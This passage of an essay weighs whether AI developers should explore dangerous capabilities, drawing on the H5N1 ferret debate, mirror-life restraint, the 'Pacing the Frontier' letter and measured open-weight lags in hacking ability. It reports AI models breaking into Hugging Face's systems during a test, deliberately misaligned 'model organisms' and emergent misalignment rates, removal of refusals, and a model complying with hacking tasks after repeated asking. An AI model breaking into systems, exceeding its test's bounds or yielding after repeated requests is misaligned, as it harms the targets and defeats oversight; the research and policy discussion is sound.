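The result is weaker evidence that a developer would act on a bad one, because it suited a company preparing a release. A bad result is more likely now. By mid-2026 the best open-weight models were roughly 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and several developers of closed models could no longer rule out High danger. Wallace and colleagues had expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued.

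### Keeping the methods from spreading

People who test dangerous models learn how to make models more dangerous, so the *Singapore Consensus* warns about sharing elicitation methods. Shevlane and colleagues add that rivals could train their own models on the test questions, and that a test result alone might encourage a government to start a weapons programme. The weapons risk is an example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

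OpenAI described its method only in general terms. Wallace and colleagues argue that, at this level of detail, the benefits of openness outweighed the help to attackers. That seems reasonable for removing refusals, since other people had already published "uncensored" versions of open-weight models. It would be harder to defend if the testers had invented a powerful new technique. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish between applying standard methods and doing original research. They compare the original research to gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new or stronger abilities, and think it may need very high security.

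The objection also weakens the distinction between measuring and building. A tester who finds a much better way to draw out a model's abilities makes the model more useful to everyone who learns the method, as a developer would by training it longer. If the method also works on other models, the measurement project has advanced the frontier.

Secrecy reduces this danger but makes the results harder to check. The *Singapore Consensus* suggests a technical compromise in which evaluators cannot directly access a model's parameters and developers cannot see the exact tests. It also supports sharing some results, such as a warning that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse. A developer could give that warning without explaining how it drew out the ability, although other developers would then have to take the warning on trust.

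### Models made flawed on purpose

Some dangerous traits are hard to study in ordinary models because they rarely appear or because nobody can be sure they are present. Researchers therefore train models to have a particular flaw and call them "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies biologists use to study disease. In June 2025, Turner and colleagues produced misaligned behaviour in very small models, which meant it could be studied with little compute.

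*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes emergent misalignment as misaligned behaviour on unrelated questions after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow task. A developer who trains a model on flawed material about one subject might therefore find that it gives harmful answers about another.

Models deliberately misaligned in one field can often give misaligned answers in others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three such models, one each for medicine, finance and sport. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its field eight times, giving 1,344 answers per model. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

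Researchers can compare a model deliberately trained to misbehave with the original and look for the internal change that produces the behaviour. They can also use it to check a detection method, since they already know the flaw is there. A very small model can probably do little damage if somebody steals it or it escapes its test. This makes training one to misbehave among the cheapest and safest forms of exploration, even though it sounds reckless.

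Domingues and colleagues note that researchers have found emergent misalignment in many datasets and model families, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. But the measurements are still rough, because the measured rate depends on the questions, who or what judges the answers, and where researchers set the cut-off. Some tests also count a loss of ability as misalignment. Domingues and colleagues tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour across eight open-weight models and 13 training datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. The finance model's higher rate is therefore not enough to show that it is the most dangerous of the three.

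As with Anthropic's small deceptive models, the results may not carry over to large models, where a flaw that is obvious in a small model might be hidden. A flaw that researchers planted might also work differently from one that arose by accident. Still, a method that cannot find an obvious flaw in a small model is unlikely to find a hidden one in a large model, so cheap experiments can at least rule out bad methods.

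### The same reasoning about conscious AI

Researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious have had a similar debate, except that the possible victims are the AI systems themselves. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued for a global moratorium on this research, because its results could help careless people build systems that suffer. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, accept that danger but reject the moratorium.

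Their main reason is that developers might create conscious systems by accident while trying to make AI more capable, so stopping the research would not prevent the harm. They cite Perceiver, an AI design whose developers unintentionally included elements of a "global workspace", a structure that some scientists associate with consciousness. They would rather "empower authorities and responsible research organisations" than ignore the risk and hope for the best. For example, if researchers identified something that consciousness requires, developers could build useful systems that lack it.

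Butlin and Lappas propose five principles:

- Research should aim mainly to prevent mistreatment of conscious AI systems and to understand the risks and benefits of consciousness in AI.
- Organisations should develop conscious systems only if this contributes significantly to those aims and they take effective steps to minimise suffering.
- They should proceed in phases, consult outside experts, and understand their existing systems before moving on to new ones.
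- They should share what they learn, except where it could help irresponsible people create conscious systems that might suffer or cause harm.
- They should not make overconfident claims about whether AI is, or could be, conscious.

The advice to understand existing systems first resembles the case for measuring current models before training stronger ones. Butlin and Lappas also borrow from the ethics of animal experiments, in which scientists try to replace animals with other subjects, use fewer animals, and refine procedures to reduce harm. Experimenting on a simpler AI system is a form of replacement, and so is studying misalignment in a very small model.

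But Butlin and Lappas allow more building than a strict supporter of measurement would. They think researchers will probably need experimental systems to make much progress, and that more valuable expected knowledge can justify greater downsides. Applied to dangerous capabilities, this reasoning would allow a company to build a stronger model whenever it expected to learn enough about safety, which is close to Anthropic's argument for working at the frontier. Consulting outside experts offers some protection against a company overestimating the value of its own research, provided the company listens to them.

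Butlin and Lappas also accept that some research, such as certain work on biological weapons, is too hazardous for anyone to do. They do not put AI consciousness research in that category, partly because they believe researchers could keep the sensitive findings secure. A developer that used the same defence for tests of hacking or biology would have to protect its methods and altered models for as long as they remained dangerous, even from former staff.

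## The case for leaving some capabilities unexplored

Butlin and Lappas accept that some research is too hazardous for anyone to do, and supporters of restraint put research on certain AI capabilities in that category. These supporters argue that even a well-run exploration of such capabilities would give too little protection to justify its risk. They therefore reject premise 3, and usually premise 4 as well.

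One argument against exploring dangerous capabilities is that doing so can create the danger it is meant to prevent. If nobody trains a model that can attack a power grid by itself, no such model can be stolen or accidentally released in a faulty test. Once a developer trains one to study it, everyone else depends on that developer to contain it.

Knowledge is also hard to take back, because deleting a model does not erase the knowledge that it worked. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) argued in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that published knowledge about viruses will be "available forever", so an estimate of the risk of misuse has to include people who might use it at any time in the future.

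Many defences work without exact knowledge of the threat. A hospital with offline backups can restore its records whether a person or a model wrote the attack. A company that makes synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences no matter who advised the customer, and better ventilation slows the spread of flu strains that nobody has seen yet. Supporters of exploration can reply, though, that people rarely pay for these measures until someone demonstrates a specific danger.

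Virologists have debated these questions since 2011 in their dispute over gain-of-function research, the longest test the argument for exploring first has had.

### The ferret experiments

In the early 2000s a bird flu called H5N1 killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Two groups, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, wanted to know whether that could change. Working separately and using different methods, both produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people.

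According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, both groups were looking for genetic markers that health officials could then watch for in wild viruses. They had some reason to think that similar viruses might evolve naturally. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that the mutations in Fouchier's virus all existed already in natural bird flu strains, though not all in the same strain. So the rival actor in premise 1 was mainly evolution in this dispute.

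Fouchier presented his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, then recommended that journals not publish the two papers, because its members feared that the details would help someone make a weapon. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it after a year, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts. By then the board had dropped its objection to revised versions and both papers were in print, so restraint had delayed the information by a few months.

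### Whether the experiments helped

Defenders of the experiments expected that knowing which mutations helped bird flu spread among mammals would let officials spot a dangerous strain early and start making a vaccine against it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did use the findings. It sent teams to Cambodia after the mutations turned up in H5N1 viruses there, and it treated similar markers as a warning about another bird flu, H7N9.

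Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Inglesby, who worked at a health security centre in Baltimore, doubted that this made anyone safer. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), they wrote that nobody knew whether the strains the CDC had picked out were more dangerous than average. The effect of a mutation depends on the virus's other genes. The strain that caused the 2009 flu pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning mutations, so officials who relied on it might have been watching the wrong viruses. Some samples of the 2009 strain did later carry the mutation, but it made them neither deadlier nor more contagious. Fouchier's own laboratory was the first to show that it had no detectable effect in that strain.

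Some defenders of the H5N1 experiments in ferrets thought the most valuable result was the proof that the virus needed only a few mutations to spread among mammals. The case for showing that an AI model has a dangerous ability is similar, since the hope is that a demonstration will persuade people to prepare. Lipsitch and Inglesby saw little sign that the ferret experiments had done so. A prominent flu researcher who had questioned the threat from H5N1 continued to question it, because results in ferrets might not apply to people. Some governments were stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby could see no effect on such preparations afterwards. They were campaigning against the experiments and did not do a systematic study, but I know of no country that changed its plans because of the results.

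They also objected to comparing the experiments with doing nothing. The same money and staff could have gone to safer flu research, better surveillance or new treatments, so the experiments had to do more good than those would have. Defenders sometimes answered that basic research brings benefits nobody can foresee, which is true, but the safer research does too. Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) traces this reasoning to the Nuremberg Code, a set of rules for experiments on people that allows a risk only if no less risky method would bring the same benefit. Lipsitch and his co-authors wanted to apply that rule to any research that endangers people, including people who are not its subjects. Premise 3 includes the same test, since it requires protection "that no safer route gives".

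### Two estimates of the risk

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the risk by multiplying the chance of an accident by the number of people it would kill. US laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, had reported four staff infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of work with dangerous organisms, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak at 5% to 60%. Together, these figures give a 0.01% to 0.1% chance that a laboratory would start a pandemic in a year of this work.

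Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that between 1% and 60% of those infected would die. Their result was 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. That is an average. In nearly every year nobody would die, and in a very rare year many millions would. (They put the death toll of such a pandemic at 2 million to 1.4 billion, but their own inputs give a lower end of about 17 million. Only a number of roughly that size fits the 2,000 expected deaths, so the 2 million is probably a slip.)

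In January 2015, Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* with an estimate for his own laboratory. He expected a worker there to catch the virus and pass it on far less often than once in 33 billion years, and called the risk negligible because the Earth is only about 5 billion years old. The table compares the two estimates, using his figure of ten people with access to the laboratory. We calculated the ratios ourselves.

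| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that a worker catches the virus | 0.2% | under 0.0001% | 2,000 |
| Chance that one infection spreads | 5% to 60% | under 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000 |
| Chance of both, per year | 0.01% to 0.1% | under 0.000000003% | about 40 million |

A small part of the gap comes from how each side counted past infections. None of the four reported infections involved a virus, so Fouchier estimated the rate at less than one per 70,000 person-years. For a group of ten people, that limit is about a fourteenth of the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

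The rest comes mostly from safeguards. Fouchier's staff handled the virus inside airtight cabinets, and he assumed that the cabinets and the staff's training made infections at least ten times rarer. He assumed that vaccination would cut the risk by a further 65%, and that prompt antiviral drugs would cut what remained by 80%. He also assumed that anyone who still caught the virus would give off 100 times less of it because of the vaccine and drugs, and that quarantine would reduce their contacts from about 100 people to one at most, for another factor of 100. He then halved the result because the virus had adapted to ferrets, not people.

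Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how much safer his cabinets and training made the work. Lipsitch and Inglesby called his factor of ten arbitrary and thought that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious at best. Some of the workers in the original accident figures were also vaccinated or treated, so Fouchier had partly counted the same protection twice. The record of zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is also weak evidence, because it is compatible with a true rate of about 0.15% a year, only slightly below the 0.2% he was disputing.

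A more serious problem is that Fouchier multiplied the safeguards' failure probabilities together, as if the failure of one made the others no more likely to fail. Quarantine and antiviral drugs are useless if nobody notices the exposure. In 2014 the CDC disclosed three accidents in which dangerous material left a secure laboratory because staff wrongly believed it was harmless, or did not know that a deadly flu virus had contaminated it. The people who received it had no reason to take precautions. If just one infection in 1,000 happened this way, with no safeguard working, that alone would make an outbreak 20 times as likely as Fouchier estimated.

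Fouchier's reasons for thinking the viruses fairly harmless also weaken his case for making them. If a strain adapted to ferrets spreads poorly among people, its mutations are a poor guide to which wild viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that only one in four of these strains is dangerous to humans. The experiments would then be a quarter as risky, but three out of four warnings based on them would be false. They also reminded Fouchier that he had once called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

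Fouchier's better argument was that natural flu has caused a pandemic about every 30 years, so the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. The comparison depends on how many laboratories do the work. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that, as of 2017, 14 laboratories were studying bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, 14 laboratories would have a combined chance of roughly 0.1% to 1.4% a year of starting a pandemic, against about 3% for nature. Even if nature is the greater danger, that is a reason to do these experiments only if they help people prepare for a natural pandemic.

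A third estimate came from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm that the US government had asked to assess the research. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* puts the estimate at a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this type of research in the United States would start a global pandemic. Because this covers the whole country instead of one laboratory, it implies a lower risk per laboratory than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, but still a far higher one than Fouchier's. Gryphon considered deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents, so including it would roughly double the total.

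Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that people with no stake in the outcome should direct such assessments. That rule would have excluded Fouchier, who ran one of the laboratories, and arguably Lipsitch and Inglesby themselves. It would also exclude a company that decides for itself whether its next model is safe enough to build.

### From a voluntary pause to a funding ban

In October 2014, after the CDC accidents, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make the viruses behind flu, SARS or MERS deadlier or more contagious in mammals. The National Institutes of Health had more than 250 active projects on these diseases. The pause affected only 18 of them, and seven of those soon received exceptions. Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause until someone had properly assessed the risks, but did not ask for a permanent end to all such work.

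A 2016 editorial, *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*, warned that the longer the gain-of-function pause lasted, the more likely it was that important experiments would not happen or would move elsewhere. The worry about work moving elsewhere is premise 1 applied to laboratories in other countries.

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began to review experiments case by case. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the reviews applied to pathogens that had been made more contagious or virulent and were likely to spread uncontrollably and cause severe disease. Naturally occurring viruses were exempt. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked the government to publish its reviews before the experiments began and to have senior officials approve them. They also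 wanted a common international approach.

The government wrote a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). In the same order, he called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". The office missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

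The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), finally appeared in July. It lists seven outcomes, including making an organism more transmissible, making it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks such an outcome, or has a substantial risk of producing it, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. If a project has only the potential to produce such an outcome, an independent review body must first check that it falls outside the ban. Researchers who find that their work may fall under the ban must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

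The definition depends on what an experiment could produce and makes no exception for laboratories with better containment. The ban therefore applies equally to careful and careless actors, at least when they seek federal funding.

The policy's main gap is privately funded research. The policy "strongly encourages" laboratories without federal funding to adopt similar procedures, and failure to do so may affect their chances of getting funds later. Stopping their experiments would require new legislation. The policy also does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new organisms, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a security concern. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The 2025 order's suspension of potentially dangerous projects remains in force until they do so and the review system exists.

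### Mirror life

The same policy bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, which nobody has made yet. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each, building proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout.

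In December 2024, the journal *Science* published a call by 38 scientists for nobody to create a mirror cell. Some of them had worked towards creating one. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build one and changed course after studying the risks.

The group's main concern was mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond properly to mirror bacteria. Many of the viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria probably could not attack them. The scientists could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

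They did not think being first would help. Doctors might be able to protect some people with drugs, but nobody could treat all the world's wild plants and animals, or recall the bacteria once they had spread. In the earlier weighing, k would be small even if the careful actor learned everything there was to learn. Built-in safeguards, such as making the organism depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, did not change their minds, since somebody else could make a version without them.

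No rival was close to making a mirror bacterium, either. The scientists thought that one was at least a decade away and would take a great deal of money and skill, so a careful project would mostly have helped others make one sooner. Researchers would lose little by not making the organism, because they can still test how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, and use chemistry to make useful ones, including possible drugs that the body breaks down slowly.

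Mirror life is the clearest case for restraint, but also an easy one, because scientists spoke up before any company had products to sell or any government felt it was behind. The American ban applies only to federally funded work, and it has not yet had to stop anyone close to succeeding.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

AI developers have made no comparable agreement to leave a capability alone. But on 28 July 2026, more than a thousand of their employees signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for the means to slow down. thezvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said society might need "the option to buy time",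 but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

The copy of the signatory list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names from the first day, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026). They included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. A rough count quoted by thezvi suggests about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the end of the first day, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google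 DeepMind. thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said that they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Micah Carroll of OpenAI went further, writing that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wanted to make sure that the option existed.

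Someone can therefore sign the letter and still accept most of the argument for exploring. The signatories were mainly thinking of the building of more capable models, especially by other AI systems, and did not object to testing models for dangerous capabilities. They agreed with premise 1 that competitors would not wait, but concluded that governments should make it possible for everyone to wait together. The letter also required very little of the companies, since it asked the government to act first. thezvi thinks this is why so many senior people could sign.

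In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on frontier developers to work together immediately on pacing AI development. They wrote in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) that such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown the same month.

### Calls for a full halt

Other people want AI developers to stop, not just slow down. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely, and strong public support for developing it. When the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported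 on the statement, more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and right.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, found the letter "Pacing the Frontier" far too mild. In comments that thezvi reproduces, he wrote that experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He also mocked the letter's suggestion that extra time would let society develop security measures, because he does not believe any human security measure could contain a self-improving superintelligence.

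Soares treats superintelligence much as the 38 scientists treated mirror bacteria. If no defence would work once it existed, finding it first would not help a careful actor prepare. Amodei believes that people can build very powerful AI safely. If he is right, some time spent studying a dangerous model could be very useful. Neither can point to a test that would settle the question, because the systems they disagree about do not exist yet. But a mistake by Amodei would be worse, because nobody may get a chance to correct it, whereas an unnecessary halt would delay the benefits of AI, perhaps by decades.

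A halt would have other drawbacks. Supporters who have worked out how a treaty might enforce one accept that it would mean giving up the American lead in AI and would hurt the industry. They also accept that inspections could expose secrets and that the enforcement powers could help authoritarian governments.

### Restraint without verification

The usual objection to leaving capabilities unexplored is that it works only if each side can check that the others have stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by carrying on whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone stopped. "Pacing the Frontier" largely accepts this objection, which is why it asks for tools to do that checking first.

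Verification matters more for some dangers than for others. Virology has never had much of it. Lipsitch and Inglesby complained in 2014 that one country usually learned about another's dangerous experiments by reading a journal. Restraint could still help, because each laboratory adds to the total risk of an accident. If all 14 bird flu laboratories were equally likely to have an accident and ten of them stopped, the total risk would fall by about 70%, even if nobody could inspect the other four.

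This reasoning applies to AI when the danger comes from the exploration itself, such as a model that escapes during a test or is stolen. Five developers running a hazardous experiment create more chances of an accident than one. The reasoning does not apply when the fear is that a hostile government will get a decisive weapon, because a single secret project would be enough to produce it. People worried about accidents or theft can ask for restraint now, but those worried about a hostile government need inspections, or at least good intelligence about what rivals are doing.

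Some kinds of restraint also don't require agreement among developers. A developer can decline to publish a powerful elicitation method, or to train deception into a large model, without giving up much advantage to its competitors. It would give up far more by refusing to build its next product.

### Where AI resembles virology

Dangerous viruses and dangerous AI models can both do harm far from where they were made, and a published method for making one can spread faster than the virus or model itself. Some safety estimates in both fields multiply together the failure probabilities of several barriers, which assumes that the barriers fail independently. The CDC accidents and the models that broke into real systems during tests in 2026 are reasons to doubt that assumption.

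A virus makes its own copies once it has infected somebody, but a frontier model needs powerful computers to run. An escaped model might therefore be easier to find and shut down, provided it has not hijacked enough machines to keep going. However, a thief can copy a model exactly over a network. Recreating a virus from a published paper still takes a laboratory and considerable skill, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model already has a working model.

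Exploring dangerous capabilities is easier to justify in computer security than it was in virology, because software can be patched. When a model finds a flaw in a web browser, the maker can repair it and send the repair to millions of machines. A vaccine against a new virus takes months even in an emergency. The same delay would apply to a pathogen designed with a model's help, so the case for exploring that capability is nearly as weak as it was for the ferret experiments. There is also no obvious patch for persuasion or deception.

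Another difference between virology and AI favours restraint in AI. Fouchier could argue that H5N1 might evolve to spread among people regardless of what virologists did. Frontier models will not evolve in the wild, so a dangerous capability would not appear if every developer held back.

Leaving a dangerous AI capability unexplored is hard because frontier models are so valuable. A flu virus that spreads among ferrets has almost no buyers, and the 2014 funding pause did not affect most flu research. An AI model's ability to find flaws in software comes largely from the general programming skill that customers pay for, so a developer usually cannot leave out the dangerous part and sell the rest. The American government could also stop much of the virus work by withdrawing its funding, but private investors pay for most frontier AI, so a similar pause would barely slow it. A government that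 wanted to stop a capability from being built would have to regulate the companies directly, which the United States has not yet done even for privately funded virus experiments.

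## Whether others would find the capability anyway

Since frontier models do not evolve in the wild, a developer that expects a dangerous capability to arrive anyway is predicting what other people will do. The prediction usually combines three claims:

- Someone will reach the capability eventually.
- Someone will reach it soon.
- The careful actor's own work does not change when that happens.

Others will plausibly find any possible and useful capability eventually, but that justifies very little. If the nearest rival is 20 years away, there is time to look for a safer defence or negotiate a ban. Premise 1 requires that others would find the capability soon, which researchers can partly check by measuring how far other developers trail the leaders. The claim about the careful actor's own work is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe what rivals would have done if the leader had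 stopped.

### How far behind other developers are

Open-weight models are the easiest rivals to measure, because anyone can download and test them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability score. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference is bigger than that sounds, because the gap in scores was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

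The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. It used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. One of the Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of February. On the network attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it.

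Lyptus Research used a different set of hacking tasks and found a similar lag of about 5.7 months, according to the news site The Decoder. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) gives the newest estimate and covers Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

| Source | Period | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
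| AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Barry and AISI used different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap has widened again. AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities, so they do not show how soon an open-weight model could help someone make a biological weapon. They also do not show whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that AISI saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

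Tests on one of AISI's simulated networks give an early indication of whether others would reach the same capability. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 did the same in May. By July the strongest closed models were completing six or seven, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed one. An open-weight model therefore completed the whole attack about three months after Mythos Preview, though much less reliably.

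Kimi K3 was much further behind at turning known software flaws into working attacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured this skill with a test called ExploitBench. The leading American models, tested with their safeguards off, gained full control of the target for 20 of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while Kimi K3 never did. A single figure for the lag in months doesn't show differences like this, and a rival that has caught up on most hacking tasks may still lack the ability that worries people most.

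The simulated network also has no defenders, so a model that completes the attack might still be unable to break into a well-defended company. AISI concluded that Kimi K3 was capable of "autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it a way in.

### What a short lag does to the head start

These figures support the claim that someone will find the capability soon. They also mean the careful actor has less time to use what it finds. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models, and by its measurements that time shrank between 2025 and July 2026.

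Suppose, to use invented numbers, that defenders can repair a twelfth of all vulnerable systems each month. They could repair 83% before an open-weight model caught up if the lag were ten months, but only 33% if it were four. In the simple weighing, a shorter lag raises p, the chance that a rival gets the capability, and lowers k, the share of harm that preparation averts.

The case for exploring first is therefore strongest when rivals are far enough behind to leave time to prepare, but not so far behind that exploration mainly helps them catch up. A lag of four to seven months might be long enough to patch a web browser, but it is probably too short to replace the control systems of a power grid.

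Developers can lengthen the head start a little by giving defenders access to a model before releasing it. The measured lags run from one model's release to another's, so the time before release is extra.

### Whether the next rival is worse

Premise 2, that the rival is hostile or less careful, depends on who comes next. On AISI's network attack test, OpenAI matched Anthropic's first result within about a month. OpenAI is not hostile, and outsiders would struggle to tell which company is more careful, since both companies' models have broken into real systems during tests. If two developers are about equally careful, little is lost when one lets the other reach a capability first.

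Premise 2 is easier to defend for open-weight models, because even conscientious developers can't control who uses a downloaded model. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks but complied after being asked again a few times. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting. Price is not much of a barrier either. One long attempt at the network attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus, but would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

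Careful people use these models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it. Openly releasing a dangerous model therefore gives it to some defenders as well, though that does not make the release safe.

Supporters of exploring first sometimes argue that a rival will soon find the capability and that the rival is dangerous, but they have a different rival in mind for each claim. The rival a few weeks behind is another large American company with its own safeguards, while the one that would let anyone use the capability to attack a hospital is several months behind. A developer that relies on both claims should name a rival that is both close and dangerous.

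### Whether the leader changes the date

All of these lags occurred while the leading developers were pressing ahead. They show how quickly other companies follow a leader, but not how quickly those companies would have got there alone. A company that follows closely may be just as capable as the leader, or it may be benefiting from the leader's work.

Some evidence suggests that a single leading developer has little effect on when a capability appears. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it must have started work on the model well before the announcement. If Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview, a similarly capable hacking model would probably have appeared within weeks.

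Suppose five developers are each a month apart. If only the leader stops, the capability arrives a month later. If all five stop, it arrives when a sixth developer manages it, perhaps years later. Each of the five can truthfully say that its own work barely changes the date, although together they determine it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the London AI safety company Conjecture, makes the same point about AI safety researchers who dismiss their own contributions to progress as too small to matter. It argues that these contributions add up if all the researchers reason this way.

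Explorers can also help their rivals reach a capability sooner, since a demonstration or a published method is an information hazard. Conjecture gives the example of prompting a model to reason in steps. For a few years, few people knew about this method outside a small circle around the text adventure game AI Dungeon. Once it was widely known, developers began training their models to reason this way, and the models became much more capable.

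A published security fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Rivals may also steal a capability they cannot develop themselves. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest protects against a determined, well-funded government. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three and are unlikely to reach the top levels within a few months. A less ambitious rival can train its own model on answers bought from the leader's model, a method known as distillation.

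Competitors may react to a leader even if nothing leaks, as Google and Meta reportedly did to GPT-3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the same could happen between countries. If one government hurries, another may become convinced that it has to hurry too, so predicting a race would help to cause one.

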